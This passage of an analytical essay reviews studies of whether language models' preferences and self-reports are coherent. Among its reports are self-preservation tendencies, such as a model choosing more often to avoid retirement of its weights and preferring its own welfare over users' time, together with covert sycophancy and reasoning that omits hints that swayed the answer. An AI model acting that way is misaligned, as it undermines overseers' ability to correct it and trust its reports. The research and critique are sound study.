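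Mazeika and colleagues interpret the habit of giving the same letter in both orders as a way of expressing indifference when the rules don't allow a model to say so. Their best evidence is a choice between a car and a sum of money. GPT-4o chose the car over $1,000 and chose $10,000 over the car, whichever option came first. With $3,000 on offer, it answered "A" in both orders. The choices at $1,000 and $10,000 are good evidence of a preference, because they don't depend on the position of the options and they shift from the car to the money as the amount rises.

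Answering "A" in both orders is weaker evidence that GPT-4o is indifferent at $3,000. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar should make it choose the money. If it would still answer "A" in both orders at $2,500 and $3,500, it has either a preferential gap or a weak preference that its bias toward the letter A overrides. Averaging over the orders gives 50% in all these cases, so the average can't distinguish them. Mazeika and colleagues also found that averaging made the utilities fit much better, which they count as strong evidence for indifference. But removing a bias would improve the fit whether or not the bias reflected indifference.

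The forced choice matters for their claim that larger models have more complete preferences. They measure completeness by how decisively and consistently a model chooses, but a forced choice doesn't let it answer that it can't rank two options. On this test, an owner who can't compare a Fabergé egg with a wedding album would look the same as one who finds them equally good.

### The price of a life

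The most widely discussed of these results concern human lives. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare outcomes involving different numbers of people from different countries, and fitted a curve for each country X:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln(N) + b_X$$

Here N is the number of lives. They calculated exchange rates by finding where two curves reach the same height. They report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They add that the same model may deny valuing one country's people over another's if someone asks it outright. That denial would conflict with the choices it makes.

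A mild preference can produce an exchange rate of ten to one if the utility curve is shallow. Suppose the curves for both countries have the same slope, a = 0.3, and every outcome has a variance of 0.5. A rate of ten to one then requires a utility gap of only 0.3 × ln 10, or about 0.69. With equal numbers of lives at stake, the model would pick the Japanese side about 75% of the time. It would still do so 25% of the time if the choice were between one Japanese life and a hundred American ones. These numbers are invented, but they show that a high exchange rate can reflect two worrying traits, a weak response to the number of deaths and a preference based on nationality.

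Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the forced choice was responsible. They had GPT-4o compare the same 11 countries, in both directions and with the same sampling setting, and rate its preference on a scale. On a four-point scale with no middle, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others, much as before. When they added a fifth, middle point labelled "No preference", it chose that point in every comparison. They conclude that such answers are largely a product of how the question is asked and don't reveal stable preferences.

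To check their results, Mazeika and colleagues had translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded the request, relabelled the options and put the questions after long stretches of computer code. The utilities hardly changed. But every version still forced the model to choose, so none could have revealed what Khan and colleagues found.

The retest doesn't show that GPT-4o values all lives equally, though. "No preference" is the answer its developers would want, so training may have taught GPT-4o to give it regardless of how it chooses elsewhere. And if GPT-4o were indifferent in the forced choices and broke ties by position, its answers in the two orders would cancel out and no country would rank above another. Some did, so something makes GPT-4o favour them, even if it's only that their names appear in more positive sentences in the training text.

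A useful test would keep the neutral option but change the numbers. Someone who values every life equally has no preference between saving one person in Japan and one in America, but would rather save five Americans than one Japanese person. If GPT-4o answered "No preference" to the second choice too, its neutrality would look like a stock reply. Until someone runs this test, GPT-4o's denial and its forced choices are both doubtful evidence of what it prefers, so the conflict between them is weak evidence that it is lying or reasoning badly.

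Khan and colleagues also varied the format of more ordinary questions. They gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and either reversed the order of the answers or asked for an answer's number instead of its words. The models' answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries. In another test, the models rated job applicants' cover letters, which GPT-4o had rewritten to sound, for example, more individualist or collectivist, or more or less cautious. Changing the number of points on the rating scale affected the ratings for five of the six cultural traits.

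Asking the models to rate the letters as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach made a clear difference to three of the traits. Khan and colleagues think these roles shouldn't lead to different views of a letter. That is debatable, because an applicant and an employer might sensibly look for different things. But there is no similar reason for an opinion to depend on whether "very important" is at the top or the bottom of a list.

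### Ladders

One can also change the options, rather than the format, and see whether the choices change as they should. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' collection and turned each into a seven-step scale, with three worse versions below the original and three better ones above it. For example, if the original were "You receive a kayak", the bottom step might be a kayak with a hole in it and the top one a kayak fit for the open sea.

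They paired each step with 30 unrelated statements that stayed the same for every ladder. Each pair went to the model 20 times, ten in each order, and the share of times it chose the step gives a win rate. Against any one statement, a ladder therefore produces a curve of seven win rates, and the curve should never go down. Someone who would rather have the ordinary kayak than a concert ticket shouldn't turn down the better kayak for the same ticket. The researchers call a curve strictly monotone if

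$$p_1 \le p_2 \le \dots \le p_7$$

With 100 ladders, each model produced 3,000 curves.

When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they preferred the better one 97.3% of the time on average. Yet only 59.5% of their curves were strictly monotone. The scores ranged from 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning down to 10.1% for a version of GLM-4.5 that had learned only to predict text. (That last model is a special case. The experimenters read its preferences from its token probabilities, and they say its trend ran the wrong way, although their one-sided test for a rising trend was significant for 87.4% of its curves. Without it, the average is 62.8%.)

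Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models' values are. They found no sign that coherence grows with model size, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning.

### How demanding the ladder test is

The contrast between 97.3% and 59.5% looks dramatic partly because the accuracy figure counts single answers, while the other counts whole curves, and a curve fails if it goes down anywhere. If each of a curve's six upward moves had an independent 97.3% chance of being in order, only about 85% of curves would pass. By the same calculation, a score of 59.5% corresponds to about 92% of the moves being in order.

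The direct comparisons look much worse if we score them just as strictly. Ajayi and colleagues report that models got all 42 comparisons within a ladder right in 817 of 1,500 cases, or 54%. Some models still show a gap. GPT-5.4 without reasoning was perfect on 70 of the 100 ladders, but only 41.3% of its curves were monotone.

Chance could also make a curve go down. Ajayi and colleagues give an example of a curve that passes, with win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90%. Suppose these are a model's true probabilities, and we estimate each from 20 independent answers. The 10% step will beat the 20% step by luck about 13% of the time, and the other five neighbouring pairs can also come out in the wrong order. Using binomial probabilities for all seven steps, we can calculate that the estimated curve would have at least one reversal about 60% of the time. A perfectly orderly but noisy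 chooser would therefore score only about 40%, lower than most of the models.

That calculation would undermine the study if the 20 answers had been independent, but they weren't. The experimenters set the temperature, which controls how much randomness there is in sampling, to 0. In principle this means greedy selection, so ten copies of the same question get the same answer ten times. The 20 trials then amount to two observations, one for each order, and the win rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Sampling noise can't explain a reversal under these conditions. (In practice, commercial services don't always repeat themselves exactly even at temperature 0.)

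Greedy selection also hides how close a choice was. Suppose a model gives a 51% probability to the ordinary kayak over the concert ticket, but 49% to the better kayak over the same ticket. Greedy selection turns this two-point dip into a fall from 100% to 0%, or from 100% to 50% if the dip occurs in only one of the two orders. Either fall makes the whole curve fail. A failure therefore shows that the model's leaning changed in the wrong direction at some step, but the change may have been very small.

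A fall in how often the model chooses the kayak also needn't mean that its preferences form a cycle. Ajayi and colleagues motivate their test with a chooser whose preferences do, who prefers the ordinary kayak to the ticket, the better kayak to the ordinary one, and the ticket to the better kayak. A fall from 100% to 50% doesn't complete that cycle, because the model then favours neither the better kayak nor the ticket. Their statistical tests for a rising trend also look more certain than they are, because the tests treat all repeated answers as separate evidence.

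The measure can also be too lenient. A flat curve counts as monotone, so the imaginary model that answers "A" to everything would have a win rate of 50% at every step and score 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score but also the smallest share of curves with a statistically clear rise, at 58%. Many of its curves were probably flat for a good reason, since someone who would rather cure a disease than own a kayak won't change their mind for a better kayak. But a model that fails to notice the improvement can get the same score as one with firm priorities.

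It is also uncertain whether each step in a ladder changes only the intended property. GPT-5.5 judged this for the original 146 ladders, and only nine passed at every step. The verdict on another 115 was inconclusive. The researchers discarded the remaining 22 and kept any of the others that passed two further tests. So at least 91 of the final 100 ladders contain a step that might have changed something else. Ajayi and colleagues also suggest that models did poorly on religion because people disagree about it, but the religion category contains only one ladder.

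Despite these problems, the study contains good evidence that models respond to improvements. The researchers fitted a formula to 80% of the pairs and used it to predict the choices in the rest. When they compared a trial in which the model chose the ladder's outcome with one in which it didn't, the formula gave the first a higher score 92% of the time on average, compared with 66% when they shuffled the steps. Models usually choose an outcome more often as it improves, but the increase isn't smooth at every step.

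### What reasoning changes

For six models, Ajayi and colleagues ran the test both with and without written reasoning. The figures are the share of curves that never went down:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
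| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning raised the score of every GPT-5.4 model by at least 17 percentage points, and the smallest model with reasoning beat the largest without it. The gains for Claude and Nemotron were small, and GLM-4.5 Hybrid did worse with reasoning. Even the best GPT-5.4 model, GPT-5.4 Mini with reasoning, failed on about a quarter of its curves.

This is compatible with Hägele and colleagues' finding that longer reasoning goes with more error-incoherence, because the two studies measure different things. Error-incoherence is how much repeated answers to one question scatter around the right answer, whereas the ladder test compares responses to different questions, none of which has a right answer. A model could become more sensitive to which kayak is better and also vary more from one attempt to the next.

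The two studies also differ in the amount of reasoning they compared. Ajayi and colleagues compared some reasoning with none, and they capped the GPT-5.4 models' output at 150 or 200 tokens. Hägele and colleagues' clearest result came from comparing longer and shorter attempts by models that were already reasoning. A few sentences of reasoning might help a model identify what has changed between two options, while several pages give it more chances to stray from the question.

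### Longer answers and existing policies

People seldom ask an assistant to answer with a single letter. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) compared short answers with long ones in five families of small models, using 1,360 everyday dilemmas. In one, a woman called Emma must decide whether to make her health status public. Telling people might express honesty and courage, while keeping quiet might express independence and privacy. For the short answers, the model chose an action. Nair and Wang then ranked 301 values with a method designed for rating players in team games, treating the values behind each action as a team.

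For the long answers, the researchers asked the models for 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those that reflected their highest-priority values. GPT-4o then labelled the value behind each argument. The rankings from short and long answers were only weakly correlated. Rankings from long answers of different lengths didn't agree well either, although those from 10 and 20 arguments were closer to each other than to those from 5. Training the models as assistants made the rankings slightly more consistent.

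It's hard to say how much of this is a change in values. The first argument a writer thinks of may be the most obvious one rather than the one that matters most to them, and GPT-4o's labels add errors. One model, OLMo, was inconsistent even between long answers to the same prompt, so its short and long answers were unlikely to agree. Nair and Wang do show that a small model's ranking of values on a multiple-choice test is a poor guide to what it will emphasise in an essay. It's not known whether this also holds for large current assistants.

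The wording of a dilemma can affect a chatbot's advice. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a study in which Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo tested whether chatbots favour policies that already exist. In one dilemma, a political adviser asks whether to pause wind turbines while birds migrate, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advised against introducing the pause, but advised keeping it when it was already in force and the adviser asked about repealing it.

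The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios, varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%, and presented each version as both a new policy and an existing one. Across 28,800 answers from six chatbots, the advice was to go ahead about 70% of the time with an existing policy and 34% of the time with a new one. On average, the odds of such advice were 7.5 times higher for existing policies. (The two overall percentages alone would give a ratio of about 4.5. The larger figure probably comes from comparing like with like before averaging.)

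Preferring an existing policy isn't always a mistake. Repealing a rule takes effort, people may have made plans around it, and its existence is some evidence that somebody once had a good reason for it. Sen's point about menus applies here, since a question's description of the world can carry information. The same study found that chatbots were more likely to recommend an electric car to someone whose old car was electric, which seems sensible if they already have a charger at home.

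But such reasons should matter only when the decision is close. The gap between 70% and 34% means that the framing changed the advice in at least 36% of the matched cases, and the trouble of a repeal seems unlikely to explain a change across such a wide range of trade-offs. The study therefore gives good evidence of a bias in policy advice, though not of a general preference for leaving things alone, because ScholarPeer reports no clear sign of one in advice about recipes or home heating.

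A model's contradictory answers can come from a habit of saying "no" rather than from conflicting preferences. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) studied responses to moral dilemmas. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models endorsed doing nothing more often than people did and, unlike people, tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased. If a model says no to both "Should I report my colleague?" and "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?", its answers conflict, but if they reflect any preference, it is for the word "no" rather than for two opposite actions.

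### Clear preferences and close calls

Much of the disagreement between these studies would make sense if models had fairly stable preferences between very different options but little more than habits when the options are close. GPT-4o chooses $10,000 over a car whichever is listed first, but at $3,000 it picks whichever option is labelled A. Models nearly always prefer the better of two steps on a ladder, and the step usually helps predict their choices, though the curves dip in places. When GPT-4o is asked to weigh the citizens of two countries against each other, it favours one country only if it can't give a neutral answer.

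On this view, Mazeika and colleagues have shown that large models rank many outcomes in a stable order, as one would expect of a system with preferences. Their exchange rates are much less reliable because they depend on the comparisons that format influences most. Khan and colleagues' survey results concern answers to questionnaires and provide little evidence for or against preferences. Ajayi and colleagues' results do concern preferences, but a strict pass mark makes those preferences look more disorderly than they are.

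The policy dilemmas fit this account least well, since the framing changed the advice across a wide range of trade-offs. They are also the most similar to what people ask assistants. A government adviser would be at fault if their view of a policy depended so heavily on whether it was already in force, even if all their choices between kayaks and asteroids were transitive.

In the invented case from the beginning, the assistant chose to keep running even though a user would lose an hour. A single forced choice like that could be a close call, decided by a tendency to pick the option labeled A. If the assistant made the same choice with the options in both orders and a neutral option available, and switched only when the user would lose, say, a month instead of an hour, it would be much harder to deny that it preferred to continue.

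## What models say about themselves and what they do

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what they choose. The two often differ. Someone may say she cares more about the climate than about money and then book the cheaper flight. Researchers have found similar gaps in language models, but we can't tell from a gap alone whether the statement was insincere, the choice was a slip, or the principle had an exception.

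### General principles and particular cases

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, wrote 23 general questions, such as whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. They put each question to the models in ten wordings, and the share of answers favouring a principle gave its stated probability. They then described concrete situations, changed one detail at a time, and counted how often the model chose the option that fitted the principle. The gap for a principle P is

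$$D = \left|\Pr(P \mid \text{concrete cases}) - \Pr(P \mid \text{general question})\right|$$

If a model endorses a principle in all ten wordings but follows it in only six cases out of ten, the gap is 0.4. These are the average gaps:

| Kind of question | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 0.241 | 0.423 |
| Risk | 0.466 | 0.260 |
| Equality and fairness | 0.203 | 0.248 |
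| Reciprocity | 0.617 | 0.288 |
| Other | 0.321 | 0.632 |
| All 23 questions | 0.371 | 0.355 |

Each category contains only four to six questions, so the differences between the two models within a category may not mean much.

On a second measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, GPT-4.1 has a much larger gap than Gemini (0.697 against 0.424). Gu and colleagues conclude that context changes GPT's underlying principles more deeply. That doesn't follow, because both measures use the same two probabilities. The divergence gives more weight to a shift that starts near certainty, so a fall from 95% to 75% scores 0.23, while an equally large rise from 50% to 70% scores 0.08. GPT's larger gap may only mean that it gave more one-sided answers to the general questions.

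Some of the deviations are consistent with what the model said. GPT said it was acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then chose to have a self-driving car swerve into one person to spare five, but not into two people. Gu and colleagues count the second choice as a deviation, but someone can accept one death to save five without accepting two. GPT's explanation is more suspicious than its choice, because it objected that swerving would harm people who weren't otherwise in danger, which was also true of the one person it had chosen to hit.

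In another example, GPT played Peter and chose a very attractive partner over a richer one of average looks. When it played Kate, with the same looks and income and equivalent options, it chose the richer partner. It explained Kate's choice by compatibility and financial security, but the same reasons would have favoured the richer partner for Peter. The only relevant difference was gender, which the explanation left out. The two choices are good evidence that GPT applied a stereotype and explained itself poorly. They are weaker evidence that it broke a principle, because the general question was whether *people* put looks before money, and GPT could answer yes without saying what Kate should do.

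Gu and colleagues also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet but left it out of the analysis because they couldn't tell which principles it favoured. Although they asked it to choose, it gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions, but it did choose in the concrete cases. They suspect that shallow training had taught it to avoid criticism by staying neutral. That may be right, but "it depends" is also a sensible answer when a question about sacrificing one life for five doesn't describe the situation.

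*Alignment Revisited* could therefore measure gaps only in models that committed to general principles. *Mind the Gap* (2026) shows that the measured gap depends heavily on whether models can answer neutrally. When models could answer neutrally about their abstract values, the ranking of the remaining values agreed much better with their forced choices in concrete cases. But many models consistently chose "Depends" or "Equal Preference" when the concrete cases allowed it, and the correlation then fell to around zero or below.

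### Choosing a task and then doing it

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object to Gu and colleagues' study on the grounds that a choice about an imaginary car is still only words. They instead had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the chosen one. In one experiment, the tasks were questions like those people post on the website Quora.

The models strongly avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Holding other features of the questions constant, the effect was −310 points on the Elo scale used in chess ratings. Given two questions that differed only in this respect, a model would choose the one with the unwelcome answer about one time in seven. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, since a user who sees only a model's answers would never notice which questions it avoids.

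This shows why conduct is worth testing separately from what models say about themselves. It doesn't show that the models are insincere about honesty, because the experimenters didn't ask what the models valued, and a person can avoid delivering bad news without lying. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Huang and others, which found that different models state nearly identical values but often behave differently from what they report.

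Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies the possible welfare of AI systems, compared one model's stated preferences with its choices. Anthropic summarised the results in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks. The model was largely consistent about which tasks it said it preferred, but among harmless tasks, these statements only weakly predicted which ones it chose. It tended to say that it preferred creative and complex tasks, but it didn't choose them over concrete and simple ones.

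Another of Eleos's tests found a closer match between what the model said and what it did. The model said it would do some tasks only reluctantly, and one version mentioned writing cheerful corporate prose. It wrote such prose without protest when told to, but it declined many of these tasks when told that the user didn't care whether they got done. It didn't do this with other mundane tasks.

*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) found robust correlations between what models said they preferred and what they did, but only in some of the models tested, and the correlations were stronger under some conditions than others.

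### Exceptions, lapses and insincerity

An assistant that says it values honesty but helps a user keep a surprise party secret has a rule with an exception. Most people who value honesty would make the same exception. An exception is probably real if the assistant can state it in advance and applies it to similar cases. The cases should also differ in a way that could justify treating them differently, as Broome required of Maurice's two ways of staying at home. The number of people in the car's path could be such a difference, but a change of name from Peter to Kate is not.

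With weak control, by contrast, the system fails to do what it has just said it will do. Anthropic describes a fault called answer thrashing, which it estimates occurred in about 0.01% of transcripts from Mythos Preview's training. The model says it intends to write one word, writes another, notes the mistake, and repeats it, sometimes many times. It would be odd to call this insincere, because the model itself keeps pointing out the error.

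Showing insincerity requires evidence that the system has information contradicting what it says. One clue is that its statements change with the audience while its conduct stays the same. The examples about cars and dates in *Alignment Revisited* don't provide such evidence, and neither does the denial of unequal exchange rates that Mazeika and colleagues report.

Developers have begun to measure this kind of agreement more broadly. In its card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), Anthropic describes about 4,100 simulated investigations, which it scored partly on how well the model's descriptions of itself matched its behaviour. The model scored about the same as earlier models on this measure. However, the judge was Claude Mythos 5, a closely related model that might miss faults the two share.

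### One question about disconnection

When two self-descriptions conflict, there may be no behavior to compare them with. Hägele and colleagues provide the clearest example. They took multiple-choice questions from a set designed to reveal dangerous tendencies, including a wish to survive. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 each question thirty times in the same words, telling it to reason step by step before answering. On one question about being disconnected, the answer switched between A and B in almost every sample.

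The wording and the order of the options stayed the same, so the changes must have come from sampling. Hägele and colleagues chose this example because it had one of the highest variances in the whole set, so it shows how unstable a self-report can be but not what is typical.

They also removed the options and let the models answer freely. They measured how much the answers varied by converting each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The answers generally varied more on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Forcing a model to choose a letter therefore doesn't fully explain the instability, though two answers can be far apart on this measure without contradicting each other.

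### Interviews about the model's own situation

Newer models give more consistent answers, at least in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 interview Mythos Preview about 50 times on each of 17 topics, such as the lack of long-term memory, varying its style and follow-up questions. A language model then scored how well the interviews on each topic agreed. The average score was above 8, where 8 meant "highly consistent".

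In a later card, for Claude Opus 5 (2026), Anthropic reports about 25 interviews on each of 41 questions. The average consistency score was 7.56 out of 10, where 8 meant essentially the same position. Anthropic instructed some interviewers to push the model towards positive answers and others towards negative ones. The model's rating of its own situation, on a scale from 1 to 7, differed by an average of 0.58 points between the two groups. That shift is small, but the rating itself was only 4.66, which is 0.66 above neutral. Anthropic found that the earliest Opus 4 models, from 2025, were easier to lead. In 259 interviews of its own, Eleos likewise found Mythos Preview much less suggestible than Opus 4.

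High scores partly result from caution, since two answers that hedge in the same way will look consistent to a judge even if they contain little else. In every interview, Mythos Preview said it was highly uncertain whether it was a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests matter morally, and its summaries of its views often consisted mostly of such qualifications. Opus 5 called its own reports unreliable in 96.9% of responses. Stock phrases can also make answers look consistent. When asked about its circumstances, Opus 4.6 began 54% of its answers with "This is a question I".

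Anthropic also asked Mythos Preview to choose between improvements to its own situation and benefits to users, varying the wording and order of the options to produce 30 versions of each choice. Its answers differed from its majority answer only 8% of the time, compared with nearly 50% for random answers. Changing the introduction had a much larger effect. Asked plainly, it preferred an improvement for itself over saving a user several hours 59% of the time. When the question was introduced as coming from Anthropic's model welfare team, this rose to 83% or 91% (the card gives both figures).

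A user's time is equally valuable no matter who is asking the model. The model may have been telling the welfare team what the team seemed to want to hear, or the introduction may have drawn the model's attention to its own interests. We can't tell which from the percentages. The blogger thezvi suggests in *Opus 4.7 Part 3* that it may be hard to prevent a model from sometimes lying in welfare interviews.

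The same tests distinguished between several meanings of "being switched off". When five Claude models had to choose between avoiding the end of the current conversation and giving a user a small benefit, they chose to avoid the end only 27% of the time on average. But Mythos Preview chose to avoid the retirement of its weights, the stored numbers that make up the model, 55 percentage points more often than earlier models did.

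Training probably accounts for much of the steadiness. Anthropic found that Opus 5's answers varied much more before post-training and were sometimes incoherent, and that most of its views settled early in post-training. Eleos found that Mythos Preview's beliefs about itself closely followed the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. The reports could still be true, since a person's values also have causes. But a model could learn to give such reports without acquiring the attitudes they describe.

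New information can also give a model good reason to change its answer. Opus 5 put the probability that it was a moral patient at 41% on average in the automated interviews, but at 15–35% in three longer interviews in which it could read internal documents and a draft of its own system card. Anthropic suggests that Opus 5 may have anchored on the lower estimates of an earlier model, whose system card it had seen. It might also have revised its estimate because of relevant information in those documents.

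### Whether the reports describe anything inside

One way to check a self-report is to compare it with the network's internal activity. Anthropic trained probes, simple programs that detect patterns associated with emotions, on stories whose characters felt those emotions. It then put 450 questions to Mythos Preview about the model's situation and compared the probes' readings with the emotions a judge found in the answers. The correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.46, so even the strongest accounts for only about a fifth of the variation.

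It isn't clear that a higher correlation would have meant more. The probes respond to emotions in any character, including a fictional one, and partly predict the tone of the upcoming text. Agreement between probe and answer could therefore mean only that the model was about to write something sad.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) requires a model's report about itself to be more than accurate to count as introspective. A model may correctly call itself a "transformer-based language model" because it learned the phrase in training. The internal state being reported must also cause the report, and the model must not work out the answer by reading its own earlier text. The report also cannot be a direct translation of the state into words, as when an impulse to say "love" produces the word "love".

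To test for a causal link, the experimenters use concept injection. They record the pattern of activity for a concept, add it to the network while the model is processing something else, and ask the model whether it notices anything unusual. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which the injected pattern represented text in capital letters, and the model reported an "overly intense, high-volume concept". The original experiments found that models can report injected concepts accurately, but not consistently.

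A model's denial that it has some internal state is poor evidence that the state is absent. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), experimenters simply asked a model whether they had injected a concept into it. The probability of "yes" was 0.2% when they had not and 0.3% when they had. They argue that models can detect earlier injections, even though the answer to this question barely shows it.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reports more positive results. The researchers changed a model's hidden activity but not the visible text, so the model couldn't find the answer by reading. They also varied where they made the change, to see whether the model's report followed it. They conclude that the model processed information about its own state before answering. But *Agentic Large Language Models* also describes a grammar test by Song and others, in which models' judgements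 of sentences matched their own probabilities no better than those of other models. That overview calls the evidence as a whole "mixed".

None of these experiments injected anything like an attitude to being switched off. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience* (2026) discusses a proposal by Ethan Perez and Robert Long to train models on questions about themselves whose answers researchers can check. If the training improved a model's answers to new checkable questions, we would have more reason to trust its answers about states nobody can check directly, though it could have learned only to answer the checkable ones.

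### Written reasoning as a self-report

The reasoning that an assistant writes before its answer may not describe how it reached that answer. To test whether it does, researchers give a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model is more likely to choose C with the hint, the hint has influenced its answer, and the researchers can check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

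What models say about themselves often doesn't match what they do. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites an earlier Anthropic study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, in which the models' reasoning acknowledged some kinds of hint as little as 25% of the time. It also cites *Lie to Me* (2026), in which a keyword search of the output of open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) found references to the hint in 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers.

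For some of these models, *Lie to Me* reports a larger gap still:

| Model | Reasoning mentions the hint | Answer mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

The hint was in the reasoning these models had just written, so lack of access can't explain why they left it out of their answers. But the omission isn't necessarily deceptive. A short answer leaves out most of the reasoning, and training may have taught the models to answer without commentary. It would be more worrying if a user asked a model whether the hint had affected its answer and the model denied it.

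The percentages also depend on the scoring method. *Lie to Me* used two automatic methods, which put overall faithfulness at 69.7% and 82.6% and differed most on hints that appealed to a user's opinion. A model can also mention a hint without admitting that the hint influenced its answer. For example, it might write "the professor suggests C, but I'll work it out myself" and then arrive at C anyway.

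Reasoning that never mentions a hint may still contain no false statements. *Thought Branches* (2025) points out that a hint could slightly bias many steps. A hint that the answer is C, for example, might lead the model to consider C first and then judge the evidence for it a little generously. Checking each sentence for errors would not reveal this kind of bias. The researchers look for it by restarting the reasoning many times from different points and seeing how the answers change.

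The reasoning that Sonnet 4 wrote before choosing A or B therefore may not explain its choice. An argument for accepting disconnection might have led to the choice, or a chance difference in the opening words might have led to both the argument and the choice.

### No attitude, or a poor report of one

If a model's answers about itself keep changing, there may be no attitude behind them. Sonnet 4 may have no view about being disconnected, and may produce whichever answer fits the reasoning it wrote. We should lean towards this explanation if its conduct varies as much as its words, and if both change with irrelevant features of the prompt. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* reports something close to this for answers to a wellbeing questionnaire, which were generally inconsistent when the experimenters changed the prompts without changing their meaning. Some narrower patterns persisted,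 so the answers weren't purely random.

The model may instead have a stable attitude that it reports inaccurately. If so, its behavior should be more consistent than its self-reports. A measure of its internal activity should also predict its behavior better than its self-reports do, and changing that activity should change the behavior. Mythos Preview's task choices fit this explanation a little better, because Eleos found weak but reliable patterns in how they differed from its self-reports. The model may have a stable tendency to choose simple tasks but have learned to describe itself as loving complex ones.

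The Sonnet 4 transcripts contain only words, so they can't show which explanation is right for disconnection. A researcher would have to give the model real tasks in which it could delay or avoid a shutdown but doing so would set the user back, and vary the size of the setback. If the model behaved the same way at each level while still giving both answers to the question, the fault would probably lie in its self-reports. If its behaviour varied as much as its answers, there would be little reason to think it had a settled preference about being switched off.

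## How to find the cause of a contradiction

To learn whether a model has an attitude that it reports badly or no attitude at all, a researcher has to change something and compare the answers. The same approach works for contradictions in general. The researcher can repeat the question, reword it or swap the options, and a possible cause becomes less likely if the answers differ from what it would produce.

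The table lists what to expect from eight causes. These are predictions from how each cause works, not experimental results. Removing the pressure means asking again without the user's objections or stated opinion. Showing both statements means putting them into a new conversation and asking whether they conflict.

| Cause | Repeat the question | Reword it | Swap the options | Remove the pressure | Show both statements | Allow time to reason |
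|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Answers vary | Same mix of answers | Same mix of answers | No change | Drops one, but not always the same one | Answers may vary more or less |
| Wording or order | Each version gets a steady answer | Answer changes | Answer changes if order is the cause | No change | Drops one | Conflict may shrink |
| Real difference in context | Each context gets a steady answer | No change | No change | No change | Keeps both and names the difference | Keeps both |
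| Deference to the user | Steady while the pressure lasts | No change | No change | Original answer returns | Sides with whatever the user seems to want | May still give way, with a longer excuse |
| Change of persona | Each persona gives a steady answer | No change | No change | No change | Ordinary assistant disowns the role's answer | Each persona keeps its answer |
| Missing knowledge | Answers vary, or one guess recurs | Guess may change | Guess may change | Still a guess | Can't tell which is right | Little help without a source |
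| Poor self-report | Words vary more than conduct | Words may change, conduct doesn't | Words may change, conduct doesn't | Words may change, conduct doesn't | May correct the words, conduct stays the same | Better-argued report, same conduct |
| Faulty inference | Conflict recurs | Conflict recurs | Conflict recurs | Conflict recurs | Keeps both, or drops one for a bad reason | A slip disappears, a lasting fault remains |

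A sensible first step is to repeat the question in the same words. If a model answers yes 60% of the time, a single reworded version will get a no 40% of the time even if the rewording has no effect, so a researcher who skipped the repetition could easily blame the wording.

Some rows are almost identical. For instance, a real difference in context and a change of persona look the same until we show the assistant both statements. A researcher can often tell them apart sooner by moving sentences from one conversation into the other, one at a time, until the answer changes. Causes can also combine, since a model that doesn't know the answer is probably easier to talk out of the one it gave.

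### Weighing the results

Suppose we want to know whether an assistant has a lasting flaw in its reasoning, one that will keep producing the same bad inference. Before seeing any contradiction, we put the chance of such a flaw at 20% (all numbers here are invented). An assistant with the flaw will contradict itself in our test 90% of the time, but one without it will still do so 40% of the time because of the other causes.

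Picture 1,000 assistants like this one. Of the 200 with the flaw, 180 contradict themselves, and so do 320 of the 800 without it. That makes 500 contradictions, of which 180 come from a flaw:

$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{contradiction}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.4} = 0.36$$

So the contradiction raises the chance of a flaw from 20% to 36%, and it is still more likely that there isn't one.

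Next we point out the conflict to each of the 500. It remains in 70% of the assistants with the flaw (126) and 10% of the others (32). If the conflict remains, the chance of a flaw is 126 out of 158, or about 80%. If it disappears, the chance falls to about 16%, slightly lower than where we started.

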